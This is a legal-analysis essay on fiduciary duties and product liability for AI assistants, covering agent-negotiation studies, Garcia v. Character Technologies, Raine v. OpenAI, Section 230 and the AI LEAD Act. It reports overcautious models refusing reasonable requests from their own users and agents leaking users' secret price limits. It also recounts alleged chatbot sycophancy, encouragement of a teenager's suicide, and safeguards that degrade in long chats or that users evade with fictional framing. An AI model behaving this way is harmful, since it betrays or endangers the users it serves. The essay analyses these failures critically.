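Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested models under pressure. In one example, a woman selling a car for $15,000 tells her AI agent privately that she would accept $12,000, and a buyer then pushes the agent to name her lowest price. Nine of the 13 models failed in at most about 20% of cases. Three failed in 54% to 75%, mostly because they refused reasonable requests from the person they were working for. Adding loyalty rules to the prompt didn't help those three and sometimes made them refuse more.

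Li and Shi also tried several kinds of training. Each one reduced either leaks or refusals but increased the other, and they concluded that the trade-off is structural. They found a similar pattern in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had trained the previous version in business skills and resistance to hostile agents, and found that this contributed to dishonesty. Without that training, the new version was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

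The trade-off may come from current models rather than from loyalty itself. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) created 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. A program plays the other side and exploits anything the AI agent gives away. Liu checked the record of each negotiation against five duties from agency law. A simple rule-based agent succeeded without a serious breach 92% of the time and never revealed a secret. Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios worked, so 92% is close to a ceiling. The 17 language models tested scored between 6% and 75%.

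Overall, 48% of the agreements the models reached breached at least one duty. In one negotiation, an internet company offered a customer a $140 credit. Her AI agent asked for $165 but added that she would need at least $145, and she got $145. Models agreed to terms worse than the user's limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, but they revealed the limit in 2% to 80%.

Liu then tried three remedies on one of the models. Adding Li and Shi's loyalty rules to the prompt reduced breaches of duty, but it also cut the share of negotiations that reached agreement from 59% to 26% and lowered the model's overall score by seven points. A checklist of fiduciary duties made no significant difference. Ordinary code meant to block unauthorised deals stopped nearly all of them, but it couldn't stop the model from giving away secrets in conversation. A company can therefore be much more confident in promising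 that its assistant will respect a spending limit than in promising that it will keep secrets. Liu tested only models that anyone can download, so the best commercial assistants may fail less often.

These failures are less damaging to the fiduciary model than they look. The internet customer's AI agent cost her money, but the company behind it gained nothing from the mistake. Kolt similarly distinguishes human agents, who often cause harm because they have the wrong motives, from AI agents, which often cause it through incompetence. A court would normally treat an incompetent negotiation as a breach of the duty of care. It would look for disloyalty in the company's own conduct, such as taking payments from the other side.

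Benchmark designers have mostly tested whether AI agents can resist outsiders. *Loyal Agents* (2026) introduces one of the largest such tests, with 10,298 samples, and extends it to financial and shopping advice. To detect self-dealing, testers would also need to vary what the company stands to gain, for example by adding and removing a commission.

### How much loyalty can a company owe?

The general-purpose objection succeeds against a duty to pursue every user's best interests in every conversation. The company often can't know what those interests are, and an assistant that acted on guesses about them would be meddling in people's choices. But the objection doesn't rule out a ban on secretly profiting from users' trust, because the company can obey that ban without knowing what is best for anyone, and the assistant can still refuse harmful requests. Divided control remains a problem for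 both duties, mainly because users can't find out which company was responsible.

This suggests that a duty can cover more of what an assistant does if it demands less. A ban on undisclosed commissions could apply to everything from tax questions to restaurant tips. It could also cover plain advice, which Warner's bill leaves out. If a woman asks which New York hotel is best and then books it herself, the company would still have to tell her that some of the hotels pay it commissions and get her consent.

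More demanding duties, such as competence and some effort to find out what the user wants, need a clearer basis. A company could owe them when the user delegates a task or when the company presents its assistant as a therapist or financial adviser. Greenwood's results suggest these duties should be imposed with care, because if companies respond to the threat of liability with long lists of cautions, their assistants may refuse ordinary requests, such as estimating what a used car is worth.

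The basic ban would not help the man whose assistant told him that his heart attack was nothing to worry about. He would need to prove that the company owed him a duty of care, or that it had sold him a defective product.

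## Is an AI assistant a product?

The man whose assistant dismissed his heart attack can sue under product liability only if the assistant is a product. Courts developed strict liability for physical goods. The commentary to section 402A gives cars, water heaters and chairs as examples, and the Third Restatement defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Services don't count, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. An AI assistant is intangible, runs on a company's own computers and produces words, so the company can argue on all of these grounds that it isn't a product.

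If the objection succeeds, the man can still sue for negligence, but he would have to show that the company owed him a duty and was careless. For a design claim, this may be only somewhat harder than proving a defect, because the two inquiries overlap. Product status matters more when the company that sold him the assistant didn't build it. A health company that put its own name on a licensed model might have been careful but could still be strictly liable for the model's defects.

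### Why courts don't treat ideas as products

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, reasoning that the information in the book was not a product, even though the physical book was. The judges feared that authors would hesitate to share ideas if they could be liable without fault. They distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, by comparing a chart to a compass.

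An assistant that identifies a mushroom from a photograph answers in sentences, like a book, but the user asks about one particular mushroom and relies on the answer as a pilot relies on a chart.

Courts have made a similar distinction in cases about violent entertainment. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of students killed in a school shooting sued companies whose video games, films and websites the killer had used. The appeals court held that the physical container can be a product, but not the ideas it carries.

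Software is harder to classify because it may not come in a physical container. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service and it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. But some judges have treated an app as a product. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product for that claim, which concerned how the app worked rather than any idea in it.

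### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

In the best-known ruling on a chatbot, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida relied on the Lyft case. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and professionals. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months and withdrew from his ordinary life. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a conversation with one of the characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment protected it.

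Conway found that some complaints in the lawsuit were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and others were about design. On design, Garcia said that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and used human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The same app can therefore be a product for one claim and not for another, so the ruling is narrower than the title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* suggests.

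The line between design and expression is clear for age checks, which have nothing to do with what a chatbot says, but much less clear for human mannerisms. Garcia objected that the characters used sounds such as "Uhm" to seem nervous. The company may have designed them to do this, but the mannerism consists entirely of text. Conway treated it as design without explaining why. She also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That can't be enough on its own, because everything a chatbot writes results from its design, so the exception for ideas and expressions would cover nothing.

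In *Garcia*, Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component. The app's use of technology that Google had made public would not have been enough, but Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and substantially helped to integrate its models into the app. A developer that works closely with a deployer could face the same claim. Conway also allowed the negligence claim. She was not persuaded that the company had control over Sewell like a hospital's over a patient, but she held that it had a duty because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. A user might therefore be able to sue over an assistant's design without proving that the assistant is a product or that the company is a fiduciary.

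Conway accepted part of the free speech defence. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but its users may have a right to receive speech, and she let the company assert that right for them. The company still had to show that the chatbots' output was speech. The defendants compared the output with video games and social media, which the Supreme Court has protected, but Conway thought they hadn't explained why the comparison held. She found Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) more helpful. Barrett suggested that an algorithm is expressive when it carries out its owner's decision to exclude a message, but might not be if the owner leaves that decision to a language model. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. She didn't hold that it was unprotected, so a company with a better argument could still win on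 this point.

The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss and so had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true. Garcia had not yet had to prove that the app was defective or that it caused her son's death. A trial judge's decision also doesn't bind other judges, and this one applied Florida law. Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

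FIRE, a group that campaigns for free speech, urged Conway in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) to let an appeals court consider the constitutional question immediately, arguing that early decisions about a new expressive technology shape later law. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), permission to appeal was denied in July 2025. In January 2026 news organisations reported that the parties had agreed to settle, which left no appellate ruling on either question.

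### The ChatGPT cases

The next important ruling may come from California. In February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered twelve suits against OpenAI from four counties to be coordinated under one judge. They include *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which parents blame ChatGPT's design for their teenage son's suicide. The plaintiffs who requested coordination wanted to avoid inconsistent rulings in a field with very few appellate decisions. OpenAI supported the request, but Matthew Raine and First County Bank, who had brought two of the other suits, opposed it.

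Murphy paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge was appointed, and he barred further proceedings on whether the complaints were legally adequate. Conway had ruled on product status at that stage, so the order postponed the question of whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

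*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits that Tech Justice Law expected to join the San Francisco proceeding in October. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week, mainly over its claims about safety. No widely reported decision has settled whether ChatGPT is a product. Under Murphy's order, any appeal would go to California's First Appellate District, where a published decision would carry far more weight than *Garcia*.

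Federal judges might reach the question sooner. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) covers a case about whether ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. The claims include strict liability. In April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the case for the state proceedings, but the reported ruling was about timing, not whether ChatGPT is a product.

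OpenAI has made its argument more directly in Florida, where it faces three federal suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its argument that ChatGPT can't be considered a product and that chatbots aren't liable when a criminal uses factual information. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the reply of one plaintiff, a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct. Her case looks harder to fit within Conway's reasoning than Garcia's was. If the harm came from facts ChatGPT gave the gunman, OpenAI can say her complaint is about information, like the complaint about the mushroom book.

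### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

Lawsuits over social media show that a claim about design can proceed even after a judge has refused to treat the platform as a product. In October 2023 a California state court dismissed the product liability claims in a large group of cases about harm to young users, but it let the plaintiffs pursue claims of negligence against all the companies and fraudulent concealment against Meta (*Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike*, 2024). Later that year, in parallel cases, a federal court in California examined the platforms' functions one by one and decided that some of the alleged defects were similar enough to defects in physical goods to support a product liability claim.

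The state cases reached a jury first. In March 2026 jurors in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* calls the verdict a precedent for thousands of similar suits and argues that California should now treat platform features as products. But the verdict doesn't support treating them that way, because K.G.M. won on negligence after the court had rejected product liability. The case is better evidence that plaintiffs can win without product liability. The companies can still contest later cases, and Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes preparations for another round of test trials in the state court.

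How lawyers framed the claims matters more for AI companies. They began to challenge the features that kept teenagers using a platform, instead of asking courts to hold the platform liable for a harmful post. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe a similar shift in mindset, "from service to product", in the suits against AI companies. The plaintiffs in San Francisco likewise complain about ChatGPT's persistent memory and constant availability, as well as particular answers.

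### Does Section 230 protect AI companies?

Social media plaintiffs had a strong reason to avoid basing their claims on posts, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Balkin wanted to trade this immunity for fiduciary duties. The immunity does not cover information that the service helped to create or develop.

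Suppose an assistant answers a question about a restaurant by quoting a customer's false claim that the kitchen has rats. The company could argue under Section 230 that the customer provided the information. That argument is very weak if the assistant makes up the claim. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, told the Washington Post in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates the content. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* also points out that a model writes new text in response to a prompt, and adds that Section 230 has not played a central role in the few individual injury suits against AI companies.

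Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues the opposite. It relies on decisions in which courts protected neutral features, such as a website's automatic recommendations of groups to join. The websites in those cases had not created the harmful content, so the decisions help an assistant that only finds and ranks other people's pages but don't help much when the assistant writes the answer.

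The defence may be rare for a tactical reason. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that AI companies would like both to keep Section 230 and to have courts treat their output as speech, but that they could lose both protections by testing this in court. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because a company that calls an answer its own speech can hardly say that someone else provided it. Character Technologies reduced this tension by relying on its users' right to receive speech.

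Recent decisions have gone against the technology companies, though none settles the matter. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter discuss *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* (2026), which suggests that Section 230 may not cover advertising content that a platform's own AI tools generate. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation suit over false statements that Google's Bard chatbot had allegedly made about him. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds that courts are increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 immunity on a motion to dismiss.

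The hardest cases will involve assistants that mix other people's material with their own. Lawfare considers Grok, the assistant that users of the social network X ask to verify posts. A user may have posted a video, but Grok's answer about whether it is genuine could be a separate piece of information. Lawfare finds no clear rule for this, but it cites an appeals court decision that requires judges to apply Section 230 claim by claim and to each piece of information separately. Under that approach, a company might be immune for a restaurant review its assistant quotes and liable for an error in the summary below it.

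### The case for calling it a service

A lawyer for OpenAI could accept that apps are sometimes products and still deny that ChatGPT is one. Its users ask questions that the company's computers answer, and they don't receive a copy of anything. This is closer to consulting an accountant than to buying a ladder. The law judges accountants by negligence, partly because nobody can promise to be right about everything. If companies were strictly liable for every wrong answer, they might block medical questions altogether, including the many that an assistant would have answered well. People would then lose information they have a right to receive.

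This is a good argument against liability for ideas, but a much weaker one against liability for features. A missing age check, for example, can be described as a defect without mentioning any idea the assistant expressed. An accountant forms a judgement about each client, while a developer distributes one model to millions of people, so a single flaw can injure many of them. It also shouldn't matter much that users pay for access and don't own a copy. As the court noted in *Garcia*, Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to companies that lease goods because the reasons for holding sellers liable applied to them too.

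Wrong advice is the difficult case. The man with the heart attack is complaining about words, just as the mushroom pickers were. But suppose tests show that the assistant misses one heart attack in ten when people describe nausea instead of chest pain. He could then say that the assistant failed as an instrument, like a chart that puts a mountain in the wrong place. That claim seems right if the company sells the assistant for checking symptoms, because people use it to learn a fact about themselves and not to hear an opinion. The claim would be much less convincing if the assistant had persuaded someone to quit a job, because the harm would come from an argument, and courts have good reasons to keep arguments out of product liability.

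### The European Union's answer

The European Union has settled part of this dispute by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, includes software in the definition of a product. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, mention AI systems and say that the developer of one should count as its manufacturer. They apply the same rule to software on the user's device and in the cloud, so a company can't avoid liability by calling its assistant a cloud service. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

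But the recitals also say that information is not a product, so Europe still has a version of the American problem. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old 1985 directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to apply grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A company whose assistant gave the same advice would cite this case. The user would reply that the assistant is software, that producing answers is its function, and that it performed that function unsafely. The new directive supports the user more than the old one did, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

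The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health, which could matter a great deal for chatbot users. In the United States, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims because state law requires a physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The directive also covers damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional use. Like American product liability, it doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as the cost of an overpriced hotel room.

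The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once the person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the person need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The company can rebut either presumption. The disclosure rule would help the man with the heart attack, who has no other way to find out how often the assistant misses the symptoms he described.

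The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. Member states must write the new rules into national law by the same date. If a state is late, a user there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The law may also differ among states that meet the deadline. The directive normally excuses a company if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the company controlled the product, but states may remove that defence under certain conditions. National law also determines whether the man can recover anything for pain and suffering.

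## When is a chatbot's behaviour a defect?

Even if a court treats an AI assistant as a product, the injured person still has to show that its design or warnings were defective and that the defect caused the harm. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine blame his suicide on the design of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Adam was 16 when he died in April 2025, and had used ChatGPT since the previous September. The case is part of the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, which had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No widely reported decision has tested the parents' claims.

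### What the parents allege and how OpenAI answers

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents allege that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and encouraged his plans. By March 2025 he was using it for nearly four hours a day. OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for risk, allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The parents say OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation or notified them.

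The complaint alleges three kinds of design defect. The model's instructions conflicted, so it failed to recognise a suicide plan. It had no automatic cut-off for conversations about self-harm. And several features fostered dependence: a memory that was on by default, human-like expressions of sympathy, and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this is bad for them. The parents claim negligence as well as strict liability, so they could still win if a judge decided that ChatGPT isn't a product.

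OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its formal answer, quoted by TechSpot, the company blames his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Its terms forbid users from asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

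PC Gamer reports that OpenAI accused the parents of quoting the chats selectively and gave the court full transcripts under seal. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the company's response "disturbing". Until the transcripts become public, outsiders can't judge which side describes them more fairly.

### A safer design

A plaintiff who claims a design defect usually needs to describe a safer design. For a chatbot, that could mean retraining the model, changing its instructions, or adding separate software that monitors conversations and intervenes. The last two are easier to prove feasible, because the company often does something similar already. The *First Amended Complaint* points out that ChatGPT refused to reproduce copyrighted books, and argues that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about suicide in the same way.

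That comparison shows that OpenAI could build a block, but not that the block would work equally well. A request for the full text of a book is easy to recognise, while signs that a person is in crisis may be ambiguous. By the parents' own account, the moderation software flagged hundreds of messages but gave a 0% risk score to an alarming image that Adam uploaded on his last day. OpenAI could argue that no reliable tool existed, but a safer design could have responded to the months of earlier warnings without interpreting that image correctly.

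The parents also cite OpenAI's earlier rules as an alternative design. From July 2022 to May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. Days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the first version of its Model Spec, which required the model to let people feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care, which still barred the model from encouraging or enabling it.

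This history helps the parents' case but has weaknesses. Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024, so he never used it under the old guidelines. Those guidelines were also narrower than the parents say, because they covered content that promotes self-harm, not every conversation about it. And a flat refusal could leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to late at night.

A narrower alternative would be easier to defend. The model could keep responding sympathetically but refuse to give any information about suicide methods, and hand the user over to human help if the danger persisted. The complaint cites an open letter in which clinicians asked for something similar. They wanted ChatGPT to respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it isn't human and directing the user to someone they trust or a crisis line.

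OpenAI might argue that its rules already prohibited what the parents describe, but that could help the parents in another way. If the Model Spec is the intended design, a reply that encourages self-harm departs from it and could count as a manufacturing defect, like the ladder's cracked rung, for which a manufacturer is liable however careful it was. A court might still call this a design defect, as the parents have pleaded, because every user gets the same flawed model.

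### What would an ordinary consumer expect?

In California the parents can also rely on the consumer-expectations test, which doesn't require them to show an alternative design. They argue that a reasonable consumer wouldn't expect a chatbot to win a child's trust and then encourage him to kill himself. Most jurors would probably agree. OpenAI could reply that people have no settled expectations of such a new technology, especially one that responds differently to each user.

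The differences between users make a defect harder to prove. Buyers of a particular ladder model all get much the same ladder, but two people who ask ChatGPT the same question may get different answers. The reply depends on their earlier messages, on what the system remembers about them, and partly on chance. A single terrible reply is therefore weak evidence of a flawed design, just as the broken axle on Tiburicio Ledesma's truck didn't prove a defect by itself. The plaintiff needs to identify a foreseeable condition under which the design tends to fail.

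A long conversation may be such a condition. Brakes that work in town but fade on a mountain descent are defective in every car of that model, even though most drivers never find out. In August 2025, on the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions. The complaint cites OpenAI's published test results for GPT-4o on instructions for self-harm. The model scored 100% when testers sent single messages, but 73.5% when they held longer conversations.

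These results may be the parents' best evidence of a defect, because they come from OpenAI and describe the model, not one user's experience. But they don't measure how often users were harmed. Testers choose which conversations to try, so a score of 73.5% doesn't mean that the model failed a quarter of users in distress.

A more recent suit in the San Francisco proceeding is harder to fit within either defect test. Charbel Habib blames ChatGPT for the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, he says the chatbot's conversations with Mathias led the boy to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions. An ordinary consumer might well expect a chatbot to discuss Greek philosophy with a teenager. If the claim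 rested only on those discussions, it would be about ideas, which courts have kept out of product liability. Habib's lawyers will need to connect the harm to a feature of ChatGPT, such as a failure to respond to signs of distress.

### Weighing the risks against the benefits

The parents also say that GPT-4o fails the risk-utility test. Some invented numbers show how the test works. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant for a year, and its design causes severe harm to 2 in every million. That is 200 cases. A proposed change would cut the rate to 1 in a million and so prevent 100 of them. If each case counts as a loss of $5 million, the change prevents $500 million of harm:

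100 million users × 1 case avoided per million × $5 million = $500 million

If the change cost $200 million in total, leaving it out would be hard to justify. At $800 million, the company would have a good defence.

The cost includes more than engineering. Suppose the change also interrupts harmless conversations for 10 million users, including nurses, novelists and people grieving for a friend. If each would have paid $30 to avoid this, the cost rises by $300 million. The change could also hurt people whom the assistant would have helped through a crisis. If it caused 30 new severe cases, the net number prevented would fall to 70 and the benefit to $350 million.

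The sum can also understate the case for a change. It leaves out less severe harms, such as months of unhealthy dependence, and it hides differences in risk. Suppose half of the 200 cases occur among 5 million teenagers. Their risk is then 20 in a million, while everyone else's is about 1 in a million. Halving the teenagers' risk would prevent 50 cases, worth $250 million, and would affect only a twentieth of users. A court should therefore consider a change limited to teenagers before concluding that safety would cost too much. The company would need to estimate users' ages, which would reduce their privacy.

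The rate of harm is the most doubtful number, because counting the users who die does not show how many deaths the design caused. The complaint quotes an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. The conversation may have harmed some of those people, helped others, and had no effect on the rest.

Even a huge experiment might not distinguish these groups. Suppose that without the assistant's influence, 140 users per million would die by suicide in a year, roughly the American rate, and that all the severe harm in the example is additional suicides. If the company gave the safer version to half of its 100 million users, it would expect about 7,050 deaths in that half and 7,100 in the other, and chance alone would often produce a larger gap.

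The burden of proof matters a great deal when nobody can measure the rate. Under *Barker*, once a plaintiff in California shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Where courts follow the Third Restatement, the plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The Raines sued in California, so OpenAI would have to justify its design. Both sides would probably rely on test results and internal documents, since neither could produce a trustworthy count of lives saved or lost.

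### Causation and misuse

The parents must also show that the design was what the complaint calls a "substantial factor" in Adam's death. Courts have traditionally hesitated to hold one person liable for another's suicide, because they regarded it as the dead person's own decision. They have made exceptions, for example when the defendant's conduct caused the mental state that led to the suicide. The parents' case resembles that exception, because they say ChatGPT displaced the people who might have helped Adam and then encouraged him.

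OpenAI points to other causes. The complaint itself quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But the design doesn't have to be the only cause, and a vulnerability the company could detect makes the harm more foreseeable. The parents also link Adam's growing use of ChatGPT to changes in OpenAI's rules. That link is weaker, because he may have used it more because his condition was worsening.

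The 100 referrals that OpenAI describes help its case if they were repeated attempts to direct Adam to people who could help. But they also suggest that ChatGPT detected the danger many times and continued the conversation anyway. The transcripts are better evidence than most suicide cases offer because they could show whether his intentions hardened after particular replies, but they can't show what he would have done without ChatGPT.

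The misuse defence depends on what OpenAI could foresee. A ladder maker must expect some people to stand on the top step, even if there is a warning label. OpenAI forbade users to ask about suicide, which shows that it expected some of them to ask, and its Model Spec included instructions for how the model should respond when they did. Misuse therefore shouldn't defeat the claim, although juries in California can reduce damages for a user's share of the fault. It would be harsh to reduce them for a 16-year-old whose supposed misuse was a symptom of his crisis.

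The defence is more convincing when a user deliberately defeats a safeguard, for instance by claiming to need the information for a novel. But if the trick is well known and works easily, the company can foresee its use too. Bernard and Hendrix report that eight state attorneys general made a similar complaint when they sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that some of its guardrails are easy to get around.

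### When the product keeps changing

Product liability law normally judges a product as it was when it left the maker's control. A ladder changes little after it is sold, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can change it overnight. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the model was defective when it left OpenAI's "exclusive control", though arguably it never did leave. A court would do better to ask how the system worked during the weeks when the user was talking to it. The user's parents would then need records of the model, instructions and safeguards in use at the time, which only OpenAI is likely to have.

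An update can also become evidence that the earlier design was defective. OpenAI announced parental controls after the parents sued. The plaintiffs call the controls superficial because parents have to find them and turn them on. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove a defect, partly because companies might otherwise put off making them. California's courts allow this in strict liability cases. The worry about discouraging improvements is weaker for a chatbot, because a company that leaves a known flaw in place risks new injuries and lawsuits every day.

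Because OpenAI can update its chatbot remotely, a delay in fixing a defect is also harder to excuse. A car maker that discovers a fault has to persuade owners to bring their cars to a garage, whereas OpenAI can correct every user's chatbot at once. But an update that makes a model warmer or more useful may weaken an older safeguard, so the company has to repeat its safety tests, including those that use long conversations, for every update.

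### Why warnings are weak

The parents also claim that OpenAI failed to warn users and their families that ChatGPT could foster dependence, that its safeguards could weaken in ordinary use, and that minors were at particular risk. This claim depends on what the company knew, or could have known, about each risk, and when. Daily Journal reports that in the federal case over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, Judge Seeborg reasoned that the risks a company knew about may differ between self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had learned "over time" about the weakness of its safeguards in long conversations. If it learned this only after April, it couldn't have warned Adam.

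Even a timely warning might have achieved little. Using a ladder doesn't undermine its warning label, but a chatbot's user may read one notice at sign-up that the system can't really understand them, then exchange thousands of messages with a system that remembers their troubles and says it is there for them. Every conversation feels like evidence that it does understand. The people in most danger may also be the least able to act on a warning. Repeating it during the conversation might not help either. The parents argue that ChatGPT's references to crisis lines created a false impression of safety while it continued the conversation.

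A warning to parents is more promising, because the chatbot hasn't won them over. They can limit a child's use or ask to see the conversations. The complaint says that an adequate warning would have let Adam's parents do this. That is plausible, though easy to say in hindsight. The attorneys general add that OpenAI's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app contributed to a false appearance of safety.

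The most useful warnings would be close to design changes. OpenAI could interrupt a long conversation to warn that its safeguards may be weakening, but if it can detect when that happens, it can also restart the conversation or direct the user to a person. Under the Third Restatement, a company generally can't substitute a warning for a reasonable design that would have removed the danger.

Companies don't have to warn about a risk that is open and obvious, such as the sharpness of a kitchen knife. A chatbot company could argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. But a man having a heart attack may know this without knowing that the assistant often misses heart attacks when people describe nausea. The risk of becoming dependent on a chatbot is even less obvious, because dependence develops slowly and comes from features that people enjoy.

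The rule could also have the strange effect of strengthening a company's defence as its product hurts more people. After dozens of lawsuits, the company could argue that any adult who starts using a chatbot in 2027 must have heard of the danger. Courts can avoid this by applying the defence only if users could recognise the danger in their own situation, and not just because they had read about it in the news.

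### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), introduced on September 29, 2025 by U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, would settle some of these disputes by statute. It would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General sue in federal court. Durbin and Hawley argue in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* that liability would make developers design for safety without prescribing how. The bill's endorsers include the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which represent families suing OpenAI.

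A claimant could hold a developer liable in four ways, by proving that one of the following caused the harm:

- The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
- The developer failed to take reasonable care in providing instructions or warnings.
- The system didn't live up to an express warranty, meaning a definite claim or promise that the developer made about it.
- The system was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. The developer is strictly liable for this.

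The warranty route could be important because a specific safety claim, such as a stated accuracy rate for detecting self-harm, would be easy to test. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. The strict liability route covers foreseeable misuse, so it would weaken a defence like the one OpenAI has raised against the Raines. The bill also defines "design" to include training, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer couldn't escape liability by saying nobody programmed a harmful reply.

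For design claims, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks, unless the design is "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A companion app for children with no safeguards against discussing suicide methods might qualify.

The clause doesn't make clear when a claimant has to prove an alternative design. It covers products that are "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase from the strict liability route, but it cross-references the negligence route. A claimant could argue that strict liability therefore requires no alternative design. The developer would reply that this makes the requirement pointless, because no claimant would choose the route that included it. Congress should specify whether the requirement applies to strict liability.

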